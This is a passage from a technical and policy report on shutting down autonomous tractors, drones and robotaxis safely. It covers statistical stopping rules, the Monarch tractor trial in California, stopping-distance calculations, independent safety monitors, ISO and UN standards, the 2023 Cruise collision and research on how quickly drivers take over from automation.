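| Score of 2 | Investigate every crash at once | 11 months | 1.0 month |
| Score of 3 | Restrict, for example by leaving the worst district | 3.6 years | 1.4 months |
| Score of 4 | Stop | 13 years | 1.9 months |
| Six crashes in a calendar month | Stop | 5 years | 1.8 months |

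Stopping at a score of 4 catches the bad update about as quickly as the monthly rule, with well under half as many false stops, so people can trust an alarm more. If a true tripling happens once in ten years, the monthly rule will produce about two false stops for each real one, while the score will produce fewer than one.

The score is slower than the monthly rule to catch a doubled crash rate, taking about six months on average instead of just under five. A fleet at the doubled rate averages one crash per half-million miles, which is the amount the score subtracts each week, so the score rises only by chance. An operator who cares about catching a doubled rate should subtract less and accept either more false stops or a higher threshold. Crashes may also cluster, for instance in a wet week, and both rules would then trigger more false stops than estimated here.

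### A worked example for a farm

This approach does not work for a farm with three tractors, because a short record without incidents cannot show that the incident rate is low. Monarch reported more than 1,300 operating hours over two years without an accident, injury or close call, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). If incidents happen at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in 1,300 hours is e^(−1,300r). That chance falls to 5% when 1,300r is about 3, which is the basis of the statistical "rule of three". The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 ÷ 1,300, or one incident per 433 hours. A tractor that works 2,000 hours a year could average four or five incidents annually and still be consistent with Monarch's record. The true rate may be far lower.

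Pooling data from many farms helps. An official of the Association of Equipment Manufacturers told a California hearing that more than 500 autonomous farm machines had accumulated 350,000 hours of safe use (Agri-Pulse, *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA*). Taken at face value, that would lower the upper limit to one incident per 117,000 hours. The pool must have grown a good deal since then. Driverless tractors farmed over a million acres in North America in spring 2026, three times the figure for 2025, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture (SAFER AG) Workshop* (2026).

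Even the pooled hours are too few to estimate the risk of death well. American agriculture has about 26 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, or one per 7.7 million hours if each worker works 2,000 hours a year. The comparison is rough, because an hour of a machine's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. But 350,000 hours without a death would rule out only rates more than about 66 times as high, and showing that the machines do no worse would take about 23 million hours without a death.

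Pooling data from more machines usually means including some that are less like the one being assessed. In a letter reproduced by Precision Farming Dealer, the manufacturers' association cited over 900 self-driving mining trucks that had covered 90 million miles with no system-related injury serious enough for a worker to need time off. The rule of three puts the rate of such injuries below one per 30 million miles, but that rate applies to ore trucks on mine roads. California officials raised a similar objection to farm data from other states, saying that vineyards and lettuce fields differ from Midwestern row crops.

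In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, John Shutske, a farm-safety engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that hours without injury are only a start, and that one also needs to know what the machine encountered in those hours and how its safety functions performed. By that standard, a thousand hours in an empty field would count for very little. Shutske proposes a better way to pool records, which is to combine anonymous data from machines with the same task and type of sensor, such as all tillage tractors with laser sensors.

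A small farm without such a pool should rely on events and warning signs. It could stop the tractor whenever someone has to jump out of its way, whenever it crosses the edge of its mapped field, or whenever it fails a morning test. Monarch's permit required a test of the detection system in the field before each working day. A farm that runs 300 such tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the system fails fewer than one in 100 of them. This result is far more useful than 300 days without an incident, but it applies only to the conditions tested, so a system that always detects a dummy standing in the open may still miss a worker crouching among the vines.

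### What happened to the Monarch trial

California has required an operator at the controls of moving farm machinery since about 1960. In 2019, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the state's workplace rules, turned down a manufacturers' request to change this. According to The Mendocino Voice, Cal/OSHA had found a "dearth of empirical study" on the safety of farm machinery without an operator at the controls. The agency then negotiated with Monarch for 19 months over an experiment that would provide some of the missing evidence.

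The resulting permit, a temporary variance from the rule, dates from 6 August 2021 and could run for up to five years. It limited the tractors to mowing, spraying and similar jobs among grapevines, and kept them off public roads and off the slopes of one vineyard. For the first 500 hours or first year, whichever ended later, a trained operator had to sit on the tractor. In the second stage, which lasted another 500 hours, the tractor could run with no one on board if someone on site had live video and could stop it. The tractors had to have worked in all four seasons by the end of that stage. A third stage would allow continued driverless work, with reports every six months.

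A single close call would block the move to the next stage. The permit defined a close call as a person having to move quickly out of the way because the tractor seemed about to touch them. In December 2021, soon after the trial began, Monarch asked the board to make nearly the same conditions a general rule. Under that rule, any manufacturer could certify that its technology had passed two 500-hour stages without a close call, incident, injury or accident.

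A thousand hours is too short a test to distinguish well between a tractor that averages one close call every 1,000 hours and one that is five times safer. The first would pass both stages 37% of the time (e^−1), and the second would fail 18% of the time.

Cal/OSHA recommended that the board refuse. Monarch had submitted data from 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries, and Berg judged this too little to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a human at the controls. The detection count, though high at more than one a minute, doesn't include the times the cameras missed a person who was there, which is the figure that matters for a shutdown.

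On 17 February 2022, Cal/OSHA staff visited the trial and found that workers had been removed from the field where the tractors were running. This defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to test whether the tractor could avoid people.

Monarch's chief of staff, Jake Winters, later blamed Cal/OSHA's own conditions. According to Agri-Pulse, he said that the trial covered spraying and weeding, when no employees would be nearby, and that the agency had banned workers from within 16 feet. The permit confirms the tasks but not the 16-foot ban. It required the tractor to slow at 16 feet and stop before 7. It also required workers on foot to wear reflective vests and barred them from napping in the field, so Cal/OSHA clearly expected some to be there.

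The permit's design may have contributed to the problem, because a company has a strong reason to keep people away from its tractors if one close call can hold up its whole programme. There is no proof that Monarch cleared the field for this reason. A better trial would have required a minimum number of encounters with people as well as a minimum number of hours.

The board's staff disagreed with Cal/OSHA and recommended an advisory committee to discuss benchmarks for detecting people, backup ways of stopping, and requirements for restarting (Kernazitskas, 2022, *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*). In June 2022 the board rejected Monarch's petition by four votes to three and did not set up the committee.

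The board later convened a committee. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* explains that Cal/OSHA also issued a memo in 2024 allowing driverless farm machines wherever no workers are in the danger zone. The rule is sensible, but it means that legal use in California will produce hardly any evidence about how these machines behave around people. The committee's staff found almost no injury data anywhere, largely because accident records do not distinguish driverless tractors from ordinary ones. *California Advocacy* (2025), from the manufacturers' association AEM, reports that the board declined to vote on the committee's proposals in November 2025 and sent the committee back to work.

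Caterpillar acquired Monarch before the permit reached its five-year limit. The sale became public in April 2026, according to Thorpe's *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor*. The limit passed in August, and Cal/OSHA does not appear to have published any final results. Later in the year, legislators left a compromise on driverless farm equipment out of a state budget bill, a decision that California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* criticizes. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board scheduled a new stakeholder meeting on the subject for 1 December 2026, according to its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings*.

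### Who should set the number

The main argument for fixed numbers is that people can know them in advance. Kernazitskas wanted uniform expectations for employers and uniform protections for workers. A fixed number also makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad month or for a regulator to keep asking for more data. Berg said Monarch had too little data but didn't say how much would be enough.

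But a fixed number can look more scientific than it is. California requires 50,000 miles of testing for cars, and 500,000 for heavy trucks, at each phase before commercial service, according to Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*. A car fleet ten times as dangerous as Waymo's human benchmark would still have about a 15% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, so the mileage can reveal problems but can't establish that a car is safe. According to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, the state also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

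Machines also differ too much for a single distance to suit them all. Seven feet may be right for a small tractor at walking pace but far too short for a large one at field speed. The 2018 edition of the ISO standard for automated farm machines specified no distances. It required a machine to raise an alarm and enter a safe state when an obstacle entered its hazard zone, but left others to set the size of that zone.

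Experts can adapt their judgement to the machine, and for a new machine their judgement may be the only guide available. Shutske notes that standard risk assessment needs the probability of each accident, which nobody knows for these tractors. Shutske would instead bring together engineers, dealers, service staff and operators to work out what could go wrong, using structured methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it.

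However, judgement is slower and costs more. One option before California's board would have Cal/OSHA approve each machine before commercial use, but Michael Miiller of the state's winegrape growers' association warned that hundreds of applications could overwhelm the agency. Judgement also depends on who takes part. Two board members with union ties objected that Monarch had left unions out of its trial. One of them, David Harrison, argued in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* that workers on farms without a union are the least likely to speak up about serious hazards. If that is right, any threshold based on reported close calls will be too lenient on those farms, however carefully the experts choose it.

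The accepted rate of harm and the rule for detecting a breach of it are separate decisions. The accepted rate, such as a number of injuries per million miles or thousand hours, is a question of values, and the people who bear the risk should have a say in it alongside the company and the regulator. Statisticians can then make the technical choice of a detection rule, such as stopping at six crashes a month or at a score of 4, once they know the accepted rate and the consequences of each kind of error.

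Monarch's permit seems a sensible model for combining fixed limits with judgement. The company and the vineyards could not waive the 7-foot limit, even if their experts disagreed with it. But two named Monarch employees could halt the tractors immediately, and Cal/OSHA could revoke the permit as soon as it believed workers were at risk, even if the tractors had met every numerical limit in the permit.

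## Stopping a tractor, drone or car without causing more harm

Monarch's tractors had to come to a full stop before anyone was within 7 feet, so they had to start braking while the person was farther away. First a sensor detects the person, then a monitor, ideally separate from the software that drives the tractor, triggers the brakes. The tractor then has to reach a safe state, in which its tool has stopped turning and it can't start moving again by itself.

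The tractor keeps rolling forward until the brakes take effect. Its software may compare several images before ordering a stop, which takes about a tenth of a second per image on Deere's first driverless model. The brakes then need a moment to build pressure. A total delay of half a second from detection to braking is plausible, but a manufacturer should measure it on the real machine with the tool attached.

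### How far the tractor travels

For a machine moving at speed v, with a delay t before it brakes and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v × t + v² ÷ 2a.

A tractor at 12 km/h (3.33 metres per second) with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 2 m/s² therefore needs

3.33 × 0.5 + 3.33² ÷ 4 = 1.67 + 2.78 ≈ 4.4 metres.

That is too far for Monarch's limits. A tractor that reacts to a standing person 16 feet away and must stop at least 7 feet away has 9 feet (2.7 metres) to stop. Solving the formula for v gives a top speed of about 8.8 km/h (5.5 mph).

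If the person walks towards the tractor at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, they cover part of the 2.7 metres during the delay and braking. The highest speed at which the tractor can stop in time then falls to about 4.8 km/h (3 mph), just under the 3.1 mph cap in Monarch's permit. At that speed, the tractor covers 1.1 metres before it stops and the person covers 1.6. The cap is therefore about right for a worker walking towards the tractor, though it looks overcautious for one standing still.

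On a 10% downhill slope, gravity also cancels about 1 m/s² of braking, half of what this tractor has, so its stopping distance from 12 km/h grows from 4.4 metres to about 7. A manufacturer that measures stopping distance on a flat, dry yard will get a figure that is too short for the steepest part of a wet field, and the speed limit should be based on that part.

Whether to spend money on faster software or better brakes depends on the tractor's speed. At 4.8 km/h, the delay before braking accounts for 60% of the stopping distance, so cutting it by a tenth of a second helps a good deal. At 30 km/h, braking itself accounts for 80%, so better brakes help more.

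### Why the stop needs its own path

If a tractor's driving software freezes while the tractor is moving, a stop button that works through that software will do nothing. Machine-safety engineers therefore keep the parts that stop a machine separate from the parts that run it. ISO 18497, the standard for automated farm machines, lists other programs running on the same processor and an erratic power supply among the causes of late detection. A monitor with its own processor and power supply avoids both.

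Such a monitor is usually much simpler than the software it checks. It might check whether anything is within a set distance of the tractor, whether the tractor is still inside its mapped field and whether the driving computer is still sending a regular signal. Because it cannot steer or plan a route, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a neural network.

The brakes can also be designed to stop the machine without a command. Springs press them on, and the monitor supplies the power that holds them off, so a cut wire, a flat battery or a crashed monitor stops the machine. Parking brakes on heavy trucks have long worked this way, clamping when air pressure escapes.

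Running the driving software and the monitor on separate processors helps less if they share a sensor. Suppose the driving software misses one person in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100 (both figures are invented). If their failures are independent, both will miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters. But suppose they use the same camera, and dirt on its lens causes one in 20 of the driving software's misses. The monitor will miss those people too, so the combined rate rises to about one in 17,000. Adding a second type of sensor doesn't fully solve this, since thick dust can block both cameras and laser sensors.

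A simple monitor causes false stops because it may not distinguish tall grass from a person. False stops are mostly a nuisance on a farm, but on a freeway, a monitor that can only brake could cause a serious crash. The monitor therefore has to detect the road and steer, which makes it nearly as complicated as the system it backs up.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for stopping automated cars, distinguishes two kinds of stop. In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the automated driving system stops the car using whatever perception and steering it still has. If a failure incapacitates the driving system, the vehicle uses a "failure mitigation strategy", a controlled stop along its existing path. This is cruder but doesn't depend on the failed system.

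### Cutting the power or keeping it on

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop for factory machines. It was not written for tractors, drones or taxis, so the matches in this table are analogies.

| Category | What happens | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The pump of a sprayer; a small weeding robot at walking pace |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and the power goes off once it stands still | A tractor pulling a tillage tool |
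| 2 | The machine brakes and the power stays on | A drone that hovers; a robotaxi at the roadside |

Cutting the power to a large tractor at once may disable its power steering and some of its braking. A Category 1 stop keeps these working until the tractor has stopped.

Under IEC 60204-1, a category 2 stop does not count as an emergency stop, because the machine keeps power and can move again. But a robotaxi still needs electricity after it stops, for its hazard lights, doors and connection to remote staff. The best compromise is probably to keep these running but prevent the drive motors from turning the wheels until someone releases them. Makers of industrial motors already offer this function, called "safe torque off". However, a car that stopped on a rail crossing would have to wait for that release before it could move.

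A tractor's implement needs its own stop. ISO treats the tractor's movement, its hitch and its power take-off (the shaft that drives the implement) as separate functions. A heavy rotor keeps spinning after the shaft is disconnected. A rotor spinning at 1,000 revolutions per minute that slows evenly over ten seconds will turn another 83 times. During that time, a worker who sees the tractor standing still might step up to clear a blockage. The machine needs either a brake on the rotor or an alarm that continues until the rotor stops.

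A raised tool can drop if the hydraulic pressure fails, so its valves should lock when the power goes off. A sprayer that stops with its nozzles open will soak one patch of crop, so the pump has to stop no later than the wheels.

A spraying drone that needs to stop should switch off its pump immediately and hover. If its motors cut out 3 metres above the ground, it lands 0.8 seconds later at about 28 km/h, and a large drone with a full tank can weigh around 100 kilograms. A fully loaded drone can often stay up for less than ten minutes, so it soon has to land. The operator should choose landing spots clear of people and power lines before take-off. Cutting the motors in mid-air makes sense only if the drone is out of control and heading for people or a road, and the ground below it is empty.

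### Stop buttons, radio stops and lost signals

An emergency stop button on the machine should latch when someone presses it, and releasing it should not restart anything. The button works well for a mechanic, a firefighter or a worker clearing a blocked tool, but it does little to protect people from a moving tractor, because anyone close enough to press it is already in danger.

A radio stop lets someone stop a tractor from a distance. In the simplest design, the handset sends a message only when the person presses the button. If the battery is flat or a hill blocks the signal, the tractor keeps going, and nobody discovers the problem until the emergency. In a safer design, the handset sends a "keep going" signal several times a second, and the tractor stops if the signal is missing for longer than a set time. A flat battery then causes an unnecessary stop rather than preventing an emergency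 one. If the time limit is too short, brief signal dropouts will stop the tractor, but each extra second lets a tractor at 12 km/h travel another 3.3 metres.

The operator's reaction time also adds to the stopping distance. If an attentive operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the button, a tractor at 12 km/h needs 9.4 metres to stop, instead of 4.4. A radio stop therefore can't protect someone who steps out 5 metres ahead. It suits problems that develop more slowly, such as a tractor gradually moving into a neighbour's field. Where one person oversees several tractors, the handset should also have a button that stops all of them, so that the operator doesn't have to identify the right one in an emergency.

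A machine's response to losing a signal should depend on what the signal was for. A tractor that detects people with its own sensors can reasonably keep working for a while after it loses the mobile connection that sends video to the farmer. It should stop if it loses the signal from its radio stop control, since a person in the field may be relying on it. A drone should hover, then either land or fly back along a route that the operator has checked for trees and wires.

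A remotely driven car is the hardest case, because it loses its driver when it loses the signal. Companies usually decide where such cars may go by looking at the quality of the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a reliable enough connection. They propose allowing the car only where a dedicated system could carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator. Streets that fail this test would be off limits even if the signal there was strong. The proposal is a concept with a worked example, so its practicality is still unknown. But it applies the safety requirement to equipment the company controls, rather than to a mobile network it doesn't.

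### What ISO 18497 asks of farm machines

In July 2024, ISO replaced its 2018 farm standard, a single document, with the current four-part version. The parts cover general design, obstacle protection, the zones in which machines may work autonomously, and verification methods. ISO says the main change to the design rules was a substantial revision to cover the wide range of functions farm machines now have.

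A manufacturer must first assess the risks, then apply the design principles to every significant hazard it finds. The part on general design covers subjects including start-up, alarms, monitoring and faults. For obstacle protection, the manufacturer must guard against the system failing to detect a person or obstacle, detecting it late, misclassifying it or getting its position wrong. The manufacturer must also prevent anyone from adjusting the system beyond the limits it has set.

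ISO lists 28 typical reasons for such errors. Some are obvious, such as fog or a worker hidden by the crop, but others are easier to overlook. A thermal camera may miss a person when the air is as warm as skin, and a raised tool can block a sensor's view. The standard states that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, and that both the manufacturer and the operator need to know the limits of the technology they use. The list is probably the most useful part of the standard for anyone designing a morning test, because each item suggests something to try.

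The standard is much less specific about distances. It defines a hazard zone, where an obstacle such as a person could get hurt, and a larger warning zone around it, from which the obstacle might enter the hazard zone if nobody acts. The recommendations on designing these zones are in an annex labelled "informative", as is the material on detection performance, which in ISO's terms means that a manufacturer can comply without following them. The clause on detection gives no minimum detection rate.

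ISO leaves the numbers to the standards for individual types of machine, which will take precedence. That is reasonable for a standard that has to cover both a vineyard mower and a 40,000-pound tractor. But until the machine-specific standards exist, two manufacturers could set very different hazard zones and both comply. A buyer should ask each manufacturer for the speed, delay, braking and slope it used to calculate its zones, and then check the calculation.

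The ISO standard does not cover work on public roads or machines built before it was published, and both exclusions matter for a shutdown protocol. A driverless tractor is outside the standard's scope while it crosses a public lane between two fields, and the older machines will remain on farms for many years.

### Where a car should stop

An automated car can stop where it is, pull onto the shoulder or drive slowly to a better place. For stopping where it is, ISO distinguishes a straight stop, in which the car brakes without steering, from an in-lane stop, in which it follows the lane until it comes to rest. On a bend, a straight stop takes the car out of its lane, so it suits only a car that can no longer follow the road.

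The manoeuvre should stop the car in the safest way possible, which is often not the quickest. It may break traffic rules. The standard doesn't cover the decision to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many situations that might require it.

Stopping in the lane becomes much more dangerous as traffic speeds up. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 37 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but 106 metres from 100 km/h. A collision at 100 km/h also involves four times as much energy. No published crash record seems to compare the stopping options for driverless cars, so the following table is based on reasoning about speed and space.

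| Road | Main danger of stopping in the lane | Usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | Blocking an ambulance or fire engine | A gap at the kerb |
| Busy city road | Rear-end crashes, and drivers swerving into the next lane | A side street or loading bay |
| Freeway with a shoulder | A rear-end crash at high speed | The next exit if the car can still drive safely, otherwise the shoulder |
| Tunnel or narrow bridge | The same, with nowhere for passengers to wait | The far end, at reduced speed |
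| Rail crossing | A train | Anywhere clear of the tracks |

The shoulder is not entirely safe either. A passing truck may drift onto it, and a stopped robotaxi can block emergency vehicles that use the shoulder to get past traffic jams.

How far a car should drive before stopping depends on what has gone wrong and how long help will take. Suppose the next exit is two minutes away, and a car that stops in its lane will stay there for 20 minutes, the average for a robotaxi blockage according to Missy Cummings. If the car would be safe once it left the freeway, driving to the exit is safer unless a minute of impaired driving is more than ten times as dangerous as a minute stopped in the lane. Driving on would probably be safer for a car that has reached the edge of its map, but not for one that has failing brakes or cannot see ahead.

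Regulators have mostly let manufacturers choose how and where an automated car stops. UN Regulation 185 will count as adopted in late January 2027 unless enough countries object within six months of the notice sent by the United Nations (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance for the UN rules, says the rules require a mitigated risk condition in certain situations but do not prescribe how the car reaches it or where it stops. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The examples of stopping places range from the car's own lane to the nearest parking spot.

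SAE has pointed out that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop. Under a related draft, the UN's global technical regulation on automated driving, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". But the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the stop a car can attain, given the limits of its driving system, from the stop people should expect, given only the road and the rest of the vehicle. A car that halts in a fast lane beside an empty shoulder may have done the best its software could do, but it still fails by the second measure, and the company can't use its software's limits as an excuse. The second measure would give approval authorities a firmer standard, and they should adopt it,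 at least for cars with no driver aboard.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

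The taxi could have avoided hitting her if it had started to brake when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. It sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

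The taxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either kept the car in place or pulled it out of traffic, depending on factors such as who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In this case the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. Cruise later disclosed a second error, in the car's map. The taxi did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane, so it tried to move there.

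Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. They could not have prevented the car from setting off, because it had already started moving without waiting for them.

A much cruder check eventually stopped the taxi. The woman's legs made a wheel slip, and the software registered that the car was not moving as it should and slowed it to a halt. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person. This is a good argument for monitors that don't need to interpret the scene, such as a test of whether the wheels are behaving normally.

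Cruise's basic design error was to let the car move again based on its own diagnosis of the crash. That diagnosis is least reliable just after a collision, because the sensors have poor coverage close to the car and underneath it. Moving unnecessarily can maim someone, while waiting unnecessarily blocks a lane for some minutes. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been influenced by public criticism of earlier incidents in which its cars had blocked traffic. If so, the company reduced traffic blockages by accepting a rarer and much worse kind of harm.

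Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car stay still until it has located every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be under it, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. This would cause some extra blockages, because many robotaxi collisions are trivial bumps. In those cases the wait could be short, provided someone answers quickly and can see the ground around the wheels.

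California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, an accusation Cruise disputed. Bloomberg's *GM's Cruise Grounds Driverless Operations Across Fleet* (2023) reported that Cruise grounded all its driverless cars two days later. Cruise then recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the update would have kept the taxi in place on 2 October. The recall report describes a change to the collision detector but no general rule that a car must stay still until a person has checked it.

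Later standards come closer to such a rule. ISO's 2024 standard for cars prohibits a driving system from returning to normal driving by itself once it has begun a minimal risk manoeuvre. But the manoeuvre can include pulling over, so the standard would not have kept Cruise's taxi still.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is stricter, though it covers only cars that park themselves, at no more than 30 km/h. A car that recognises it has been damaged must go directly to a minimal risk condition, which it may leave once a driver takes over manually. Tests must also show that someone outside the car can override the system or switch it off. The damage rule may not protect a person trapped under the car, because the car can react only to damage it recognises and trapping someone may not damage it.

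## Handing control to a person in the driving seat

Instead of stopping when it nears the limit of its operating domain, a level 3 car can issue a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume driving. If the driver responds in time, the car doesn't have to stop in a live lane. But the driver may have been reading a book, and may need more time to take over than the car has left.

### From the alarm to steady driving

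Suppose the car is approaching roadworks at 120 km/h and sounds an alarm for the driver, who is reading a book, to take over. The driver has to notice the alarm, look up, put the book down, and get both hands on the wheel and a foot near the brake. They also have to work out which lane is closed, how fast the traffic ahead is moving and whether there is a car alongside. The driver can't choose sensibly between braking and changing lanes until then, and takes a while longer to drive smoothly again.

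These stages overlap, and the hands are often ready before the driver understands the situation. In their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) note that the time people take to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex.

Most researchers measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The measure doesn't cover what happens afterwards. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites two research groups that found stable driving almost impossible in some situations, and both recommended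 that the car stop automatically without asking the driver to take over.

A driver's first input can also be wrong. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, describes a June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas. The driver overrode Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a level 2 system, by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car exceeded 70 mph on a 30 mph street and hit a house, killing someone inside. Investigators have not yet established the cause, but software that treats any pedal press as proof of a competent driver would have treated this one the same way.

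### How long people take

The largest pool of evidence is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages under individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

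Drivers take longer to resume control when they are given more time. In studies that compared a short time allowance with a long one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with the long one. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats. The 2.72 seconds therefore reflects both what people chose to do and what they were able to do, so it would be a mistake to treat it as either a human limit or a safe allowance.

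Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
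| An alarm with sound, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and sound each rest on five or fewer studies. The result for handheld devices is firmer. Watching a film on a fixed screen delays a takeover much less than using a handheld phone, so Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover might be urgent.

Drivers also switch between distractions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, tested 32 people in a simulator and found that varied tasks and frequent switching significantly affected how they took over control. An experiment that assigns everyone a single task may not show this effect.

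Age has no consistent effect on how quickly drivers take over, even in studies that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by becoming less absorbed in other tasks, or by taking over promptly out of caution. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger drivers, but another experiment found no significant difference.

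Studies disagree about how traffic affects takeover time. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover times fell by about 11% with each step up in traffic volume, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that traffic made takeovers slower. Drivers need time to look around in traffic, but traffic may also make them feel rushed. A faster takeover isn't necessarily a better one. Several studies in the older analysis recorded fast takeovers with dangerously hard braking or steering.

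For a shutdown protocol, the slowest drivers matter more than the average. A minority of people take far longer than the rest to take over, and conditions that raise the average takeover time also tend to widen the spread. Some participants never responded, and the averages are too low because they exclude these people.

### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator are in no danger, so they may feel less need to hurry than they would on a motorway. But they also know that an alarm is coming, which may make them respond faster.

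In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers in Delft varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task. The request to take control came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over, when a collision was 7 seconds away. The 37 participants in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) could see a countdown and had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take control by pressing a red button on the steering wheel. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), people in a simulator built around a vehicle had 4 to 10 seconds' warning of roadworks. Some were reading a book they had chosen. Pressing the brake immediately gave them control of both steering and speed.

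Such experiments are good for comparing conditions but much less good for predicting how long a driver will take to resume control on the road, where the first request may come after months of uneventful trips. According to Zhang and colleagues, drivers respond about half a second faster when they can anticipate the request.

Sleep is particularly hard to study realistically. For *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, researchers attached electrodes to participants' heads and asked them to sleep or stay awake in a simulator until a request to take over interrupted them after 5 to 60 minutes. This is much closer to real sleep than just closing their eyes. Every participant had practised a takeover beforehand, which helps isolate the effect of sleep but leaves out people who have never done one.

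Records from real cars have a different bias. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers. The people involved were probably test drivers watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time allowance. They point out that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, which a study of averages cannot capture.

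### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. To return control to the driver, the software issues a "transition demand", and whatever the driver was watching on the car's own screens must switch off at once. If the driver does not resume control, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least 10 seconds before starting one unless the car or the driving system has a severe failure.

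The system is still driving while it waits those 10 seconds. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres before it begins to stop, so the software has to be able to drive that stretch by itself. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system to brake or swerve, and a handover does not satisfy that requirement.

UN Regulation 185, the broader regulation of 2026, lets the system complete a handover when the person is "suitably engaged". The criteria in the present text are contact with the steering wheel and eyes directed at the area relevant to driving. Both checks are sensible, but someone can hold the wheel and face the road while thinking about something else. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers level 2 driver assistance, acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement". GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning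 (DDAW) System* (2026) describes a further regulation that sets requirements for systems that detect signs of fatigue, but a driver can be wide awake and still unaware of what is happening on the road.

In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed changes to Regulation 185 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Instead of touching the wheel, the person would have to be in a position to operate the controls. Their gaze could move between several relevant areas, which makes sense because a careful driver checks the mirrors. They would also have to have responded appropriately to the handover, which is the most useful of the three tests because it depends on what the person does with the car.

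The same group wants the system to give up control gradually as the driver takes it, and to take some back if the car begins to respond unsafely. That might help a driver who oversteers in panic, but it could also hinder one who swerves for a good reason the software hasn't detected, so it would need careful testing.
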